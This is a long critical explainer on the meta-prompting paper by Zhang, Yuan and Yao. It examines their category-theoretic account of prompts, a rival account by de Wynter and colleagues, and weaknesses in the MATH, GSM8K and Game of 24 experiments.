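# Meta Prompting for AI Systems: the category-theoretic account of prompts by Yifan Zhang, Yang Yuan and Andrew Yao

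## What a meta-prompt is and where the paper came from

A prompt is the text a person gives a language model to get a response. *Meta Prompting for AI Systems*, by the computer scientists Yifan Zhang, Yang Yuan and Andrew Chi-Chih Yao, is about how to write prompts for problems that take some reasoning. People often help a model with such a problem by showing it a few similar ones, already solved. Zhang, Yuan and Yao instead give the model an outline of a solution, with the steps to take, their order and the form the answer should have. They call this outline a meta-prompt. It contains no solved examples, and anyone can reuse it for a whole family of tasks. They describe meta-prompts using category theory, a branch of mathematics, and report tests on school mathematics, competition mathematics and an arithmetic puzzle.

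### Three prompts for a quadratic equation

Suppose someone wants a model to solve 2x² + 5x − 3 = 0. The simplest prompt is the question with no examples or guidance.

A few-shot prompt puts solved examples before the question. The paper's example solves 3x² + 4x − 5 = 0. The coefficients are a = 3, b = 4 and c = −5, so the discriminant, b² − 4ac, is 16 + 60 = 76. Because this is positive, the equation has two real roots, (−4 ± √76)/6, or roughly 0.79 and −2.12. The new equation follows, and the model has to work out for itself that it should reuse the method but not the numbers. The example also doesn't show how to handle an equation with no real roots.

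The paper's meta-prompt for the same job has no numbers from any particular equation. It has labelled fields for the problem, the solution and the final answer, and the solution field holds seven steps, which in paraphrase are:

1. Read off the coefficients a, b and c.
2. Work out the discriminant, b² − 4ac.
3. Check whether it is positive, zero or negative.
4. If positive, find the two real roots with the quadratic formula.
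5. If zero, find the single root, −b/2a.
6. If negative, find the two complex roots.
7. Report the roots.

A model that follows these steps on 2x² + 5x − 3 = 0 gets a discriminant of 49 and the roots 1/2 and −3. The steps also cover equations with no real roots. But someone who already understood quadratics had to write them, doing in advance the generalising that a few-shot prompt leaves to the model.

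The templates behind the paper's main results are much less detailed. Zhang, Yuan and Yao tested them on MATH, a set of competition problems (5,000 in their test), and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems (1,319). Each template has a slot for the question and instructions to begin with the sentence "Let's think step by step", set out the reasoning clearly, and finish with the answer in a box. The templates contain nothing about algebra, geometry or how to tackle any kind of problem. So "meta-prompt" can mean either a full procedure for one narrow family of tasks or a general format for writing up an answer. The MATH and GSM8K scores are evidence about the general format, and we can learn little from them about how a detailed procedure like the quadratic one would perform.

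The instruction to think step by step comes from chain-of-thought prompting, which Jason Wei and colleagues introduced in 2022. It gets a model to write out intermediate reasoning before its answer, which helps because a model produces text a piece at a time and can use what it has already written. Wei and colleagues did this by including worked examples in the prompt. Takeshi Kojima and colleagues found a version without examples, which *Meta-Prompting* (Suzgun and Kalai, 2024) describes as simply adding "Let's think step by step" to the question. The MATH and GSM8K templates therefore contain all of this older technique, and finding out what the rest of a template adds would require comparing the full template with that sentence alone.

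The kind of model that receives the prompt also matters. For MATH and GSM8K, Zhang, Yuan and Yao used base models from Alibaba's Qwen family. A base model has been trained only to continue text, not to follow instructions. Given only an equation to solve, it may well continue with a second exercise, since textbooks often print exercises in lists. The traditional remedy is to include solved examples in the prompt, so that the model continues their pattern of question, working and answer. In version 9 of the paper, Zhang, Yuan and Yao claim that a sufficiently large base model needs only a description of the pattern, without examples, to behave as if it followed instructions.

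One reason to drop the examples is length. A few-shot prompt has to include them every time, and they take up tokens, the chunks of text that models read and that companies charge for. The other reason is fairness. Zhang, Yuan and Yao presented the work at a 2024 workshop as *Meta Prompting for AGI Systems*, and in that version they say their method allows fairer comparisons than few-shot prompting. The idea is that a few-shot score depends partly on which examples the tester picks. This seems partly right, but somebody has to pick the wording of a template too, and a different wording might suit a different model.

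### Other things called meta-prompting

Suzgun and Kalai posted a different method with almost the same name in January 2024, two months after the first version of Zhang's paper. Their instructions make one model, GPT-4 in their main experiments, a "conductor" of other copies of itself. The conductor reads the problem and either gives a final answer or names an expert, such as a mathematician, and writes instructions for it. A program extracts those instructions and sends them to a fresh copy of the same model, which receives nothing else. The program then adds the expert's reply to the conductor's running transcript, and the loop repeats up to a fixed number of rounds. If the conductor neither answers nor calls an expert, the program adds an error message and lets it try again. Experts cannot exchange messages with one another. One of them can write and run Python code.

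With the Python expert included, this method beat the bare question by 17.1% on average over tasks that ranged from chess positions to sonnets. The two methods are easy to mix up, since both do without solved examples and both were tested on the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. But the conductor gets the same instructions whatever the task and divides up the problem as it works, while a meta-prompt in Zhang's sense sets out the steps beforehand, and the model answers a MATH or GSM8K problem in one go. Because the methods differ in these ways, the 17.1% gain is not evidence for or against Zhang's templates.

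In everyday use, "meta-prompting" often means asking a model to write a prompt. Someone who wants to summarise a pile of contracts might ask a chatbot for a good prompt for the task, and then use it. By contrast, a person wrote the quadratic template and gave it to the model. The paper calls its counterpart to the everyday sense Recursive Meta Prompting (RMP), in which one model call proposes changes to a prompt and another uses the result to solve the task.

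### Categories and functors

Zhang, Yuan and Yao make a mathematical claim about how tasks and prompts relate. The claim relies on two ideas from category theory, which grew out of topology in the 1940s.

A category is a collection of objects with arrows, or *morphisms*, between them. For example, the objects could be railway stations and the arrows train journeys, each going from the station where it starts to the station where it ends. There can be several different journeys between the same two stations. If one journey ends where another begins, a traveller can join them into a longer one. Joining has to be associative, which means that with three journeys in a row, joining the first two and then adding the third gives the same result as joining the last two and then putting the first in front. Every station also needs an identity arrow, the "journey" of staying put, which changes nothing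 when joined to another journey. The definition only restricts how the arrows combine, so the objects can be anything.

A functor is a map from one category to another that respects this structure. Imagine that the railway closes and the operator lays on buses. The plan assigns a bus stop to every station and a bus journey to every train journey, between the matching stops. It is a functor if staying put at a station becomes staying put at its stop, and if the bus journey for a joined train journey is the same as the separate bus journeys joined together. For a functor F and two arrows f and g, with f first, the conditions are

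F(identity of A) = identity of F(A), and F(g ∘ f) = F(g) ∘ F(f),

where g ∘ f means "f, then g".

These conditions are weaker than they may look. The operator could assign every station to the same stop and replace every train journey with staying put. The plan would still be a functor, because staying put twice in a row is still staying put. In the paper, the first category consists of tasks and the second of prompts, so how much we learn from calling the map between them a functor depends a great deal on what else Zhang, Yuan and Yao require of it.

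### Ten versions and three authors

The paper first appeared on 20 November 2023 as "Meta Prompting for AGI Systems". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI about as capable as a person in all areas. The second version names Zhang as its only author. Yuan and Yao had joined by 2024, when all three were named on a poster at an ICLR workshop on theory and practice in deep learning. ICLR is one of the main machine learning conferences. Workshops generally review papers less strictly than the conferences that host them.

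In the poster's abstract, Zhang and colleagues ground the method in both category theory and type theory, which sorts expressions by kind so that a slot for a number accepts only a number. They extend the method to images, audio and video, and describe a model writing its own prompts as a significant leap in AI's autonomy. The poster still has "AGI" in its title, where the paper now has "AI". They have kept revising the paper, with version 7 in February 2025, version 8 in July 2025, version 9 in December 2025 and version 10 in August 2026.

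Yang Yuan is an associate professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, where his main research applies AI to traditional Chinese medicine. He writes on his own page that he turned to category theory because he wants to formalise medicine as an algebraic system, and that it can also help characterise what foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most current AI, can do.

Zhang was a student in the research group that Yuan leads with Yao, the winner of the 2000 Turing Award. According to the group's page, Tsinghua University's *Structural Intelligence*, Zhang was there from 2021 to 2025 and then left for a doctorate at Princeton. The page lists "On the Power of Foundation Models", in which Yuan, as sole author, proves a theorem about the limits of prompting, among the group's achievements, but not the meta-prompting paper. The omission is weak evidence, since the list is short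 and plainly a selection, but together with the single name on version 2 it suggests that the idea began with Zhang and that Yuan put his name to it later. It is fair to hold Yuan to the versions he signed, but it would be a stretch to call meta-prompting his theory.

Version 9 of the paper still shares an idea with Yuan's work. Yuan expects that a key question for AI will be how to split a complex task into many simple ones, solve them separately and combine the solutions. Version 9 makes much the same claim for prompts.

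Zhang, Yuan and Yao report the same benchmark figures in versions 9 and 10 of the paper, but in version 10 they claim much less for both the figures and the mathematics.

| Subject | Version 9 (December 2025) | Version 10 (August 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts as a functor | The functor guarantees that a strategy for breaking up a problem carries over to modular prompts. | The functor preserves identities and composition. It does not by itself make a prompt correct. |
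| Recursive Meta Prompting | A monad, a structure for collapsing nested steps into one, makes the refinement of prompts "associative and stable". | A monad keeps a log of edits, and how one groups the edits makes no difference. Nothing guarantees that the loop settles down or that accuracy improves. |
| MATH and GSM8K | The Qwen-72B base model scores 46.3% and 83.5%. The authors call this state-of-the-art and put the MATH score above that of GPT-4 from March 2023. | The scores are the same, and the abstract has no comparison with other systems. |
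| Game of 24 | A model-written program solves all 1,362 puzzles, at a tiny fraction of the cost of other methods. | The original experiment reported 100% success, which still needs an exact check against the inputs and outputs. One model response served every puzzle, so the token counts are not comparable with those of methods that handle each puzzle separately. |

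## How the paper describes prompts with functors and monads

Zhang and colleagues use a functor to relate tasks to prompts, and a monad to describe a model repeatedly editing a prompt. Version 10 of the paper has more careful definitions of both.

### Tasks, prompts and the map between them

In version 10, the objects of the task category T are task schemas. A schema describes a kind of task, such as solving a quadratic equation with real coefficients. An arrow f: X → Y is an explicit procedure for turning a task of kind X into one of kind Y. In the prompt category P, an object is a set of prompts that share a layout, and an arrow is a function that turns every prompt in one set into a prompt in another. The functor M: T → P assigns a set of prompts M(X) to each task schema X, and a prompt transformation M(f) to each task transformation f. It has to satisfy

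M(id) = id and M(g ∘ f) = M(g) ∘ M(f).

The identity law means that if the task doesn't change, neither does the prompt. The composition law means that if the task changes by f and then by g, adapting the prompt to both changes at once gives the same result as adapting it to each in turn.

Version 9 is much looser, since any method of relating two problems counts as an arrow between them. In a category, an arrow from A to B and an arrow from B to C must compose into an arrow from A to C. Resemblances between problems don't always do this. Problem A might resemble B because both involve triangles, and B might resemble C because both require finding an area, while A and C have nothing in common. Version 10 allows only explicit transformations that compose with one another.

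The paper's own worked example, the quadratic template, involves a single task, so it doesn't illustrate the composition law. Consider instead a word problem about a garden that is 3 metres longer than it is wide and has an area of 10 square metres. Let f turn this problem into the equation w(w + 3) = 10, and let g rewrite the equation in the standard form w² + 3w − 10 = 0. Suppose the prompt for word problems has one section, which holds the problem. M(f) adds a section with the instruction "Write an equation for the unknown", and M(g) adds another with "Move everything to the left-hand side". For M to be a functor, M(g ∘ f) must add both sections, in the same words and order, and M(id) must add nothing.

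Both laws are easy to satisfy. A prompt writer can choose a section for each basic step and build the prompt for a longer sequence by adding the sections in order. The laws then hold whatever the sections contain, as long as no two different sequences count as the same transformation.

The functor laws start to restrict M when different sequences of steps amount to the same thing. Suppose T also has an arrow r that turns the equation back into the garden problem, so that f followed by r changes nothing. Then M(f) followed by M(r) must leave the prompt unchanged, so M(r) has to delete the section that M(f) added. A program that only adds sections would break the law. Zhang and colleagues don't specify any equalities of this kind, so calling M a functor restricts the prompts very little. M could even assign the same set of prompts to every task and never change any of them. That would be enough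 to describe the MATH experiment, in which every problem gets the same template.

### When a model does the rewriting

The laws are much harder to satisfy if a language model adapts the prompts freely. If the model is asked to adapt the garden prompt to the same task, it may change "Write an equation" to "Carefully set up an equation". The identity law then fails, because the text should have stayed the same. If the model is asked to go straight from the word problem to the standard form, it may well write one section, "Express the problem as ax² + bx + c = 0", where two separate requests would have produced two sections, so the composition law fails. Models also usually pick their words partly at random, so the same request can produce different text, and in that case M(f) isn't even a function.

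In version 10, Zhang, Yuan and Yao concede that functoriality is "a condition to be verified or enforced by construction". They allow a model to propose the mapping only if someone then checks it against the functor laws.

The main result about M is a compositionality theorem: if h = g ∘ f, then M(h) = M(g) ∘ M(f). This is the composition law with h written in place of g ∘ f, and the authors prove it by citing that law. In the appendix to version 9, they acknowledge that it follows from the definition of a functor. They assume from the start that M obeys the functor laws. The theorem would have had some content if they had built a particular M and proved that it obeys them.

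Anyone who knows the quadratic formula can write the template for quadratic equations without category theory, and the model receives only the text. The vocabulary has nevertheless spread to IBM's *What is meta prompting?*, an explainer for general readers, which presents type theory and category theory as the basis of the technique and the functor as the way it works.

### Why a well-built prompt can still give wrong answers

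If both laws hold, the two ways of building the garden prompt give the same text, so a model with the same settings will do equally well with either. But the laws don't guarantee that the prompt is a good one. For example, M(f) could add the instruction "Add up the numbers in the problem", and M(g) could add "Subtract one". M would still be a functor, because these sections combine in the same way as the sensible ones, but a model that followed them would report a width of 12 metres when the right answer is 2.

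Even when a prompt has sensible sections, a model might be good at setting up equations and at rearranging them but still make mistakes when it has to do both together. The functor cannot rule this out, because T contains tasks and P contains prompts, and neither contains the model's answers. Version 10 also lets users count two prompts as equal if they match under an agreed rule, such as ignoring line breaks. Such prompts can still be different strings, and models sometimes respond differently to them.

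The account still offers a design rule for software that assembles prompts. Zhang and colleagues compare M to a compiler, a program that translates code from one language into another. Their compiler would take a sequence of stages, such as parse, compute and verify, and produce a prompt with a section for each. The identity and composition laws are decent tests for such a program. For example, they would catch a bug that put "You are an expert mathematician" at the top of the prompt on every run. Running the compiler with no stages would change the prompt, which violates the identity law. Compiling two stages separately would produce two copies of the sentence, while compiling them together would produce one, which violates the composition law.

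A prompt can label one field as a string and another as a list of reasoning steps, much as a programming language assigns types. But version 10 of the paper points out that the labels alone do not enforce anything. A separate program has to read the model's reply and reject it if the fields are wrong.

### A loop that edits prompts

Recursive Meta Prompting (RMP) changes one prompt over several rounds. It needs a task, a limit on the number of rounds, and a "meta-meta-prompt", which contains standing instructions for improving prompts. The example in version 9 directs a model to pick out the main concepts and difficulties in a document, define the core task, and write a structured prompt for it. In version 10 the loop goes as follows:

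1. Start with a basic prompt for the task.
2. Give the meta-meta-prompt, the task and the current prompt to a model, the *proposer*, which suggests an edit.
3. Check the edit with a *validator*. If the edit is invalid, go to step 6.
4. Apply the edit and keep the new prompt.
5. Compare the new prompt with the old one. If they count as converged, or the rounds have run out, go to step 6. Otherwise return to step 2.
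6. Give the final prompt and the task to a model, the *executor*, which produces the answer.

The executor runs only once, at the end. Prompts aren't tested before then, so the proposer gets no information about whether its last edit helped, and the loop keeps harmful edits as readily as useful ones. A single invalid edit also ends the process without a retry.

In version 9's cruder loop, the model rewrote the whole prompt each round without a validator, and it had access to the original task only through the current prompt's description. When the loop stopped, it discarded the newest prompt and used the previous one. According to version 10, RMP produced the short MATH template.

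### The monad in version 9

Version 9 describes this loop as a monad on the category of prompts. A monad is a functor R from a category to itself, with two operations that must obey certain laws. For lists, the *unit* puts an item into a list by itself, and the *multiplication* flattens a list of lists into one list. Wrapping a list in another list and then flattening the result must give back the original. Under the associativity law, flattening three layers of lists must give the same result whether one starts with the inner two layers or the outer two.

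In version 9, R turns a prompt into an improved prompt, the unit turns a task description into a structured prompt, and the multiplication collapses "a prompt about how to refine a prompt" into a single refinement. But if R(P) is the improved version of P, then R(R(P)) is P after two rounds of improvement, not a prompt about refining prompts. The multiplication would then map the twice-improved prompt back to the once-improved one. The authors also give no reason to think that a model's rewriting obeys the monad laws.

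Meta Prompting for AI Systems then states a theorem that refinement is "associative and stable". The proof sketch is roughly that a monad obeys the associativity law, so the order in which one collapses nested refinements makes no difference. But associativity is part of the definition of a monad, so calling R a monad already assumes it. Nothing supports the word "stable". A stable process normally settles down, or at least isn't thrown far off course by a small disturbance, and associativity implies neither. Addition, for example, is associative, but repeatedly adding 1 never settles on a value.

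### The log of edits in version 10

Version 10 replaces R with the Writer monad, which pairs a value with a log. Here the value is a prompt and the log is a script of edits. Let Σ be the set of valid scripts, write s1·s2 for "apply s1 and then s2", and let e be the empty script. Joining scripts is associative, and joining e to a script leaves it as it was. Mathematicians call a set with such an operation a *monoid*. For each set of prompts X, the definitions are

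W(X) = X × Σ

unit: p → (p, e)

multiplication: ((p, s1), s2) → (p, s1·s2).

The unit starts an empty log for a prompt, and the multiplication joins two logs into one. Neither changes the prompt p. A separate function, the *action* ρ, applies the edits. It must satisfy ρ(p, e) = p and ρ(ρ(p, s1), s2) = ρ(p, s1·s2). The second equation means that applying two scripts in turn has the same effect as joining them and applying the result.

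This time the laws hold. Flattening three nested logs gives either (s1·s2)·s3 or s1·(s2·s3), depending on the order, and these are equal because joining scripts is associative.

For an example, take a prompt with two lines, "Solve the equation" and "Put the answer in a box". Let *a* be the edit "append a checking step", which adds the line "Check the answer", and let *d* be "delete the last line". The order of the edits matters:

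- **a, then d:** the checking step appears and disappears again, which leaves the original two lines.
- **d, then a:** the instruction about the box goes, and the prompt becomes "Solve the equation", "Check the answer".

It takes three edits, such as *a*, *d*, *a*, to show that the grouping doesn't matter. In (a·d)·a, the first pair cancels out and the final *a* adds a checking step to the original prompt. In a·(d·a), the first *a* adds the checking step, and the pair then deletes it and adds it back. Either way, the prompt ends up with three lines: solve, box, check.

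The action has to work for every script and every prompt in the set, so the example needs a rule for deleting the last line of an empty prompt. If the layout requires an instruction about the box, *d* would sometimes produce a prompt outside the set. The algorithm's validator can reject an edit because of the particular prompt it would apply to. The monad has no such step, and version 10 leaves invalid edits to be handled outside the model.

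Associativity also assumes a fixed list of edits. In the loop, the proposer chooses each edit after reading the prompt that the previous edit produced. If someone asked it for two edits at once, it might choose different ones, and the mathematics would not determine which pair was better.

With the Writer monad, anyone who keeps the original prompt and the log can replay the edits, or combine several into one, and always get the same prompt. This doesn't imply that the loop converges or that the prompts improve. A proposer that suggested *a* in every round would produce a valid log and add one more checking step to the prompt each time, until the rounds ran out. Zhang and colleagues now claim only that edits can be replayed and combined in this way, and they treat stopping rules, correctness and measured performance as separate matters.

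### A rival account

A search found no OpenReview reviews or other published criticism of the formalism, so version 10 is the closest thing to a published critique of version 9. *On Meta-Prompting*, by de Wynter, Wang and colleagues, proposed a rival way to describe prompting with categories in December 2023, a month after the first version of Zhang's paper. Neither group cites the other.

In this theory the objects are sets of strings, and the arrows are prompts. "Summarise this" is an arrow from passages to summaries. The identity arrow is the instruction to return the input, and composing two arrows means running one prompt on the output of the other. The arrows therefore include the model's work, whereas Zhang's category P contains only the text of prompts. To make this possible, de Wynter and colleagues assume that the model is deterministic and follows every instruction correctly. They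 say they do this for simplicity, and list it among the theory's limitations. They are therefore assuming that the model gets the answer right, which Zhang's version 10 leaves to experiment.

By "meta-prompting" they mean the everyday practice of having a model write prompts. In their notation Zˣ is the collection of prompts that lead from X to Z, and a meta-prompt is an arrow from some context Y, such as a user's draft essay, to Zˣ. They prove three things:

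- **A lemma about tasks.** If one can always reword one task's description into the other's, there is a functor between the categories for the two tasks.
- **A theorem about generality.** For any two tasks there is a meta-prompt that serves both, even if no functor connects them. In practice, one writes a general prompt with a slot for the task description.
- **A corollary about equivalence.** Some arrow leads from any meta-prompt to any other.

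The lemma and the theorem are flawed because a functor always exists between two of these categories. One can send every object to the empty string and every prompt to the identity, just as the railway operator could send every train to a single bus stop. The lemma's condition is therefore unnecessary, and the theorem's "even if" covers no cases. The corollary is similarly weak because an arrow from one meta-prompt to another need not preserve anything useful. De Wynter and colleagues say that their framework is too coarse to show that one approach to meta-prompting beats another. Their claim that meta-prompting outperforms fixed prompts rests on an informal argument that a prompt written for a particular text can suit it better than one written in advance.

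They did test that claim, using two tasks with 300 samples each. GPT-4 suggested ways to improve a text in one task and ways to continue or connect passages in the other. Three professional annotators ranked three model-written prompts against three fixed ones for suitability, and separately ranked the outputs. The model-written prompts ranked in the top three about 70% of the time and their outputs about 60%, compared with 50% by chance.

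That is decent evidence that people prefer suggestions tailored to their text, although some of the alternatives were weak. The fixed prompts for improving a text only asked for a shorter version, a longer version or an explanation that a small child could follow. Unlike Zhang's meta-prompts, the instructions for writing prompts also included examples, such as "Talk more about [topic]". And the rankings don't test the theorems, whose truth doesn't depend on which prompts the annotators preferred.

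## What the experiments on MATH, GSM8K and the Game of 24 show

The functor and monad laws don't establish whether a prompt produces right answers, so the practical case for meta-prompts depends on the experiments. Most of the evidence comes from MATH and GSM8K. The Game of 24 result is higher, at 100%, but has much less to do with prompting.

### Scores on MATH and GSM8K

Zhang and colleagues used one fixed template for each benchmark and took one answer per problem, so the scores are pass@1, the share of problems the model answered correctly. A rule-based program checked each response against the official answer using SymPy, a Python algebra library that can match equivalent forms such as 1/2 and 0.5.

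The table compares these scores with chain-of-thought (CoT) scores for the same base models. The last column gives each gain as an approximate number of problems.

| Model and test | CoT | Meta-prompt | Gain in points | Extra problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-72B, MATH | 35.2% | 46.3% | 11.1 | 555 of 5,000 |
| Qwen-72B, GSM8K | 78.9% | 83.5% | 4.6 | 61 of 1,319 |
| Qwen-14B, MATH | 24.8% | 28.9% | 4.1 | 205 of 5,000 |
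| Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 61.3% | 64.8% | 3.5 | 46 of 1,319 |

Version 10 adds intervals for the 72B model. A 95% interval extends about 1.4 percentage points either side of 46.3% on MATH's 5,000 problems, and about two points either side of 83.5% on GSM8K's 1,319. These intervals account for chance in the selection of test problems, which can't explain most of the gains. The exception is the 14B model's 3.5-point gain on GSM8K, which is just small enough to be chance if we treat the model's two scores as independent samples.

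The intervals leave out every other source of error. A reworded template might score several points higher or lower, the checker might grade some answers incorrectly, and some of the test problems might have been in Qwen's training data. A larger test would shrink the intervals but wouldn't remove these sources of error.

In version 9, Zhang and colleagues also claim that the 72B model beats models with extra training in mathematics. On GSM8K, the best of these in their table, MetaMath-70B, scored 82.3%, which is 1.2 points or about 16 problems behind, too small a gap to show which is better. The claim is stronger on MATH, where a copy of Qwen-72B trained on the MetaMathQA set of mathematics questions scored 41.7%. At the smaller size, the claim fails on GSM8K. Qwen's own 14-billion-parameter mathematics chat model scored 69.8%, according to the *Qwen Technical Report* (2023), five points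 more than the base model with a meta-prompt.

The larger model gained more from the template on both tests. This may be because bigger base models are better at following a described format, but two sizes from one family are weak evidence for that.

### Where the baselines came from

The gains are only as reliable as the CoT scores they are calculated from, and it isn't clear who measured those scores. Zhang and colleagues cite Qwen's report next to the 14B baseline in their GSM8K table, which suggests that they copied the figure, although the citation may only identify the model. Qwen's published tests used eight solved examples in the prompt for GSM8K and four for MATH, according to a copy of its benchmark page on Mintlify, a documentation site.

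If Zhang and colleagues did copy the baselines, the two columns differ in more than the prompt, because Qwen's team would have used its own checker and text-generation settings. The checker could matter a lot, since a base model doesn't always end its answer cleanly. The MATH template instructs the model to put the answer in a box and then repeat it in a sentence that begins "The answer is". In the few-shot prompt that Zhang and colleagues print for comparison, each solution instead closes with a statement of the answer that ends "I hope it is correct." A checker that looks for a box could miss a right answer in the second format. One that compares text, without SymPy, could reject a right answer because the model wrote a fraction differently. Either mistake would lower the baseline and make the template look more effective than it is.

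MATH scores can come from different test sets. The *Qwen Technical Report* reports its chat models' scores on a set by Lightman and colleagues, which contains 500 of the benchmark's problems, while Zhang and colleagues used 5,000. A score of 35% on 500 problems has a margin of error of about four points either way, so it matters which set a baseline comes from.

The experiments lack a control that uses only the sentence "Let's think step by step", with the same model, settings and checker. If that sentence alone scored about 46% on MATH, the rest of the template would have added nothing, whereas a score of 35% would mean that the structure accounted for most of the improvement. Either result, or anything in between, seems possible. Scoring the few-shot prompt with the same checker would also help separate the effect of dropping the examples from the effect of changing the checker.

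Zhang and colleagues also don't test other templates. If several people each wrote a template from the same description, the spread in scores would show how much depends on the wording. In version 10, the cross-reference on sensitivity to the template is broken and reads "Sec. ??". Recursive Meta Prompting (RMP) produced the short MATH template, but Zhang and colleagues don't compare templates from different numbers of rounds, so the score isn't evidence that the rounds helped.

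Later work supports dropping the examples, at least for newer models. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) compared prompts with and without solved examples on mathematics problems. For recent models such as the Qwen2.5 series, the examples did not improve reasoning over a plain instruction to reason step by step, and their main effect was on the format of the answer. Because the plain instruction did just as well, the result also casts some doubt on the idea that a template needs an elaborate structure. It makes the checker a bigger concern too, because a change in format can look like a change in ability.

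Beating the March 2023 version of GPT-4, which scored 42.5% on MATH, was a striking result for an open base model at the time, even if the prompts weren't the same. But the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) lists a model with only 4 billion parameters that scored 97.0% on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH. A prompt that gained 11 points in 2023 could add at most 3 points to that score, so a new trial would need harder problems.

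### One program for 1,362 puzzles

In the Game of 24, the player must make 24 from four whole numbers between 1 and 13, using each once, with addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. For 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is (10 − 4) × (13 − 9).

For this test Zhang and colleagues used MP-CR (Meta Prompting for Complex Reasoning), a longer template for a model that can run code. It casts the model as a distinguished mathematician and programmer. The model has to offer hints, split the problem into smaller questions, and for each question sketch an answer, write code, run it and then commit to an answer. The experiment went like this:

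1. A user uploaded a file of 1,362 puzzles to OpenAI's Assistant, a service that gives a model access to Python.
2. The user asked the model to recall the rules and plan a solution, with code, for any four numbers a, b, c and d.
3. The model wrote one Python program that reads the file and searches for solutions to each puzzle.
4. The program ran on all the puzzles and saved the results.
5. The user also asked the model to check the first five puzzles and calculate the overall success rate.

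The program picks two of the four numbers, combines them with one of the four operations, and puts the result back with the other two. It does the same with the three numbers it now has, and then with the last two, trying every possible choice at each step. There are 12 ordered pairs at the first step, 6 at the second and 2 at the third, each with four possible operations, which makes at most 48 × 24 × 8 = 9,216 sequences. The reported average was 0.08 seconds per puzzle, or less than two minutes for the whole file. The language model has no part in this stage, as version 1 of the paper acknowledges.

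The abstracts of versions 8 and 9 attribute the Game of 24 result to the Qwen-72B base model, but version 7 attributes it to GPT-4. GPT-4 is much more plausible, because the experiment used OpenAI's Assistant, which runs OpenAI's models. The prompt for the Game of 24, MP-CR, is quite different from the short templates for MATH and GSM8K, which involve no code, although version 9's abstract attributes the results on all three tests to "a single" meta-prompt.

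The user's message also contained help specific to the Game of 24. It included a reminder that intermediate results may be fractions and a sample puzzle, 3, 3, 7, 7, without its solution. The reminder is useful because the solution is (3 + 3/7) × 7, which a program that kept only whole numbers would miss. The user also told the model to use code and to process the puzzles as a batch. So the user had already chosen the strategy, and the model's job was to write a short search program.

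### Why the token counts aren't comparable

Zhang and colleagues compare MP-CR with the method in *Tree of Thoughts* (2023), by Shunyu Yao and colleagues. (Shunyu Yao is not the Yao who co-wrote the meta-prompting paper.) There, the language model does the searching itself, in text. Given 4, 9, 10 and 13, it proposes several possible next steps, such as 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10. It then rates each proposal "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", based on how likely the remaining numbers look to reach 24. The search continues from the more promising proposals. From 4, 4 and 10, the step 10 − 4 = 6 leaves 4 and 6, which multiply to 24.

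This takes many calls to the model for every puzzle. Zhang and colleagues list the two methods side by side:

| Per puzzle | Tree of Thoughts | MP-CR |
|---|---|---|
| Model sessions | 61.72 | 1/1,362 |
| Tokens generated | 5,500 | 8,000/1,362 ≈ 5.87 |
| Cost | $0.74 | about $0.0003 |
| Success rate | 74% | 100% |

The figure of 5.87 tokens per puzzle is an artefact of the number of puzzles in the file. The model generated about 8,000 tokens once, and Zhang and colleagues divided them among 1,362 puzzles. The figure would have been about 8,000 for a single puzzle, which is more than Tree of Thoughts uses, and 0.008 for a million. The count per puzzle for Tree of Thoughts doesn't fall in this way, because the model has to run a new search for each one. In version 10, they accept that the counts for the two methods aren't comparable.

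The tests differed as well. Shunyu Yao and colleagues took their 1,362 puzzles from 4nums.com, which orders them by how long people take to solve them, and tested their method on only 100 of the harder ones, numbers 901 to 1,000. More importantly, they were asking whether a model can plan and search in language, which a Python program that does the search doesn't test. The program is the better choice for someone who only wants the answers, so the experiment does offer a sensible lesson about using code.

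### A score that could hardly have been lower

Version 1 gives the user's instructions for calculating the success rate as "if the solution is not empty, you count 1 for that". Version 9 rewords the rule without changing its meaning. But when the program fails to solve a puzzle, it stores the text "No solution found", which isn't empty. Under the rule as written, a program that failed on every puzzle would have scored 100%.

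The printed program doesn't include the lines that calculate the rate, so the model may have counted more sensibly than the user asked. It probably made no difference, because all the puzzles seem to have solutions. There are 1,820 ways to choose four numbers from 1 to 13, allowing repeats, and 1,362 of them can make 24. *Tree of Thoughts* doesn't say whether all its puzzles have solutions, but it also has 1,362 of them. *Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds* (2024) used the same puzzles and generated all the solutions to each with an algorithm, which also implies that solutions exist.

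Since the program tries every combination, it should reach 24 on every solvable puzzle. It divides using rounded decimals instead of exact fractions, but this shouldn't cause errors, because it accepts only results within a millionth of 24 and no wrong answer can come that close with numbers this small. The 100% is therefore probably correct as the share of puzzles on which the search reached 24, but the program may not have saved a correct solution for all of them.

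The trouble is in how the program writes its solutions down. It works with intermediate results, and afterwards replaces each result in the text with the calculation that produced it. For 2, 5, 8 and 13, the search can go as follows:

- It subtracts 2 from 5 to get 3, and has 8, 13 and 3 left.
- It finds that ((8+13)+3) makes 24.
- It looks for the first "3" in that text, to replace it with (5-2).
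- The first "3" is the last digit of 13, so the program saves ((8+1(5-2))+3).

The saved text has lost the 13 and Python can't evaluate it, so it isn't a solution. If we read the missing sign as multiplication, it comes to 14. The program also finds ((5-2)+(8+13)) for the same numbers, where the replacement works because the 3 comes first. It saves both, so this puzzle has a correct solution and a corrupt one. We can't tell from the success rate whether every puzzle has at least one correct solution in the output.

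A proper checker would read each saved expression, confirm that it uses each of the four original numbers once, and evaluate it with exact fractions. Zhang and colleagues give a corrected checker in version 10 and say that the 100% result needs to be verified again. Version 10 also contains a rewritten prompt, so anyone repeating the original experiment would need the prompt from version 1.

If the check finds a valid solution for every puzzle, we will know that GPT-4 wrote a correct search program with this prompt, but not whether MP-CR helped. An exhaustive search for the Game of 24 is a standard programming exercise, and the same model might well have written one in response to the user's message alone. One could easily test this by sending the message many times with and without MP-CR and counting how often each produces a working program. The 1,362 puzzles can't replace those repetitions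 because they all depend on a single program, which gives the experiment a sample size of one for judging the prompt.

Version 1 also shows MP-CR applied to one MATH problem, about rewriting an infinite double sum. This single example illustrates the format but can't support a general claim about accuracy.

### Prompts that models refine

According to Zhang and colleagues, version 0.1 of their agent wrote the MP-CR prompt for version 0.2, which they present as an example of a model programming itself. They don't compare the two agents on any set of problems, so version 0.2 could be better, worse or about the same.

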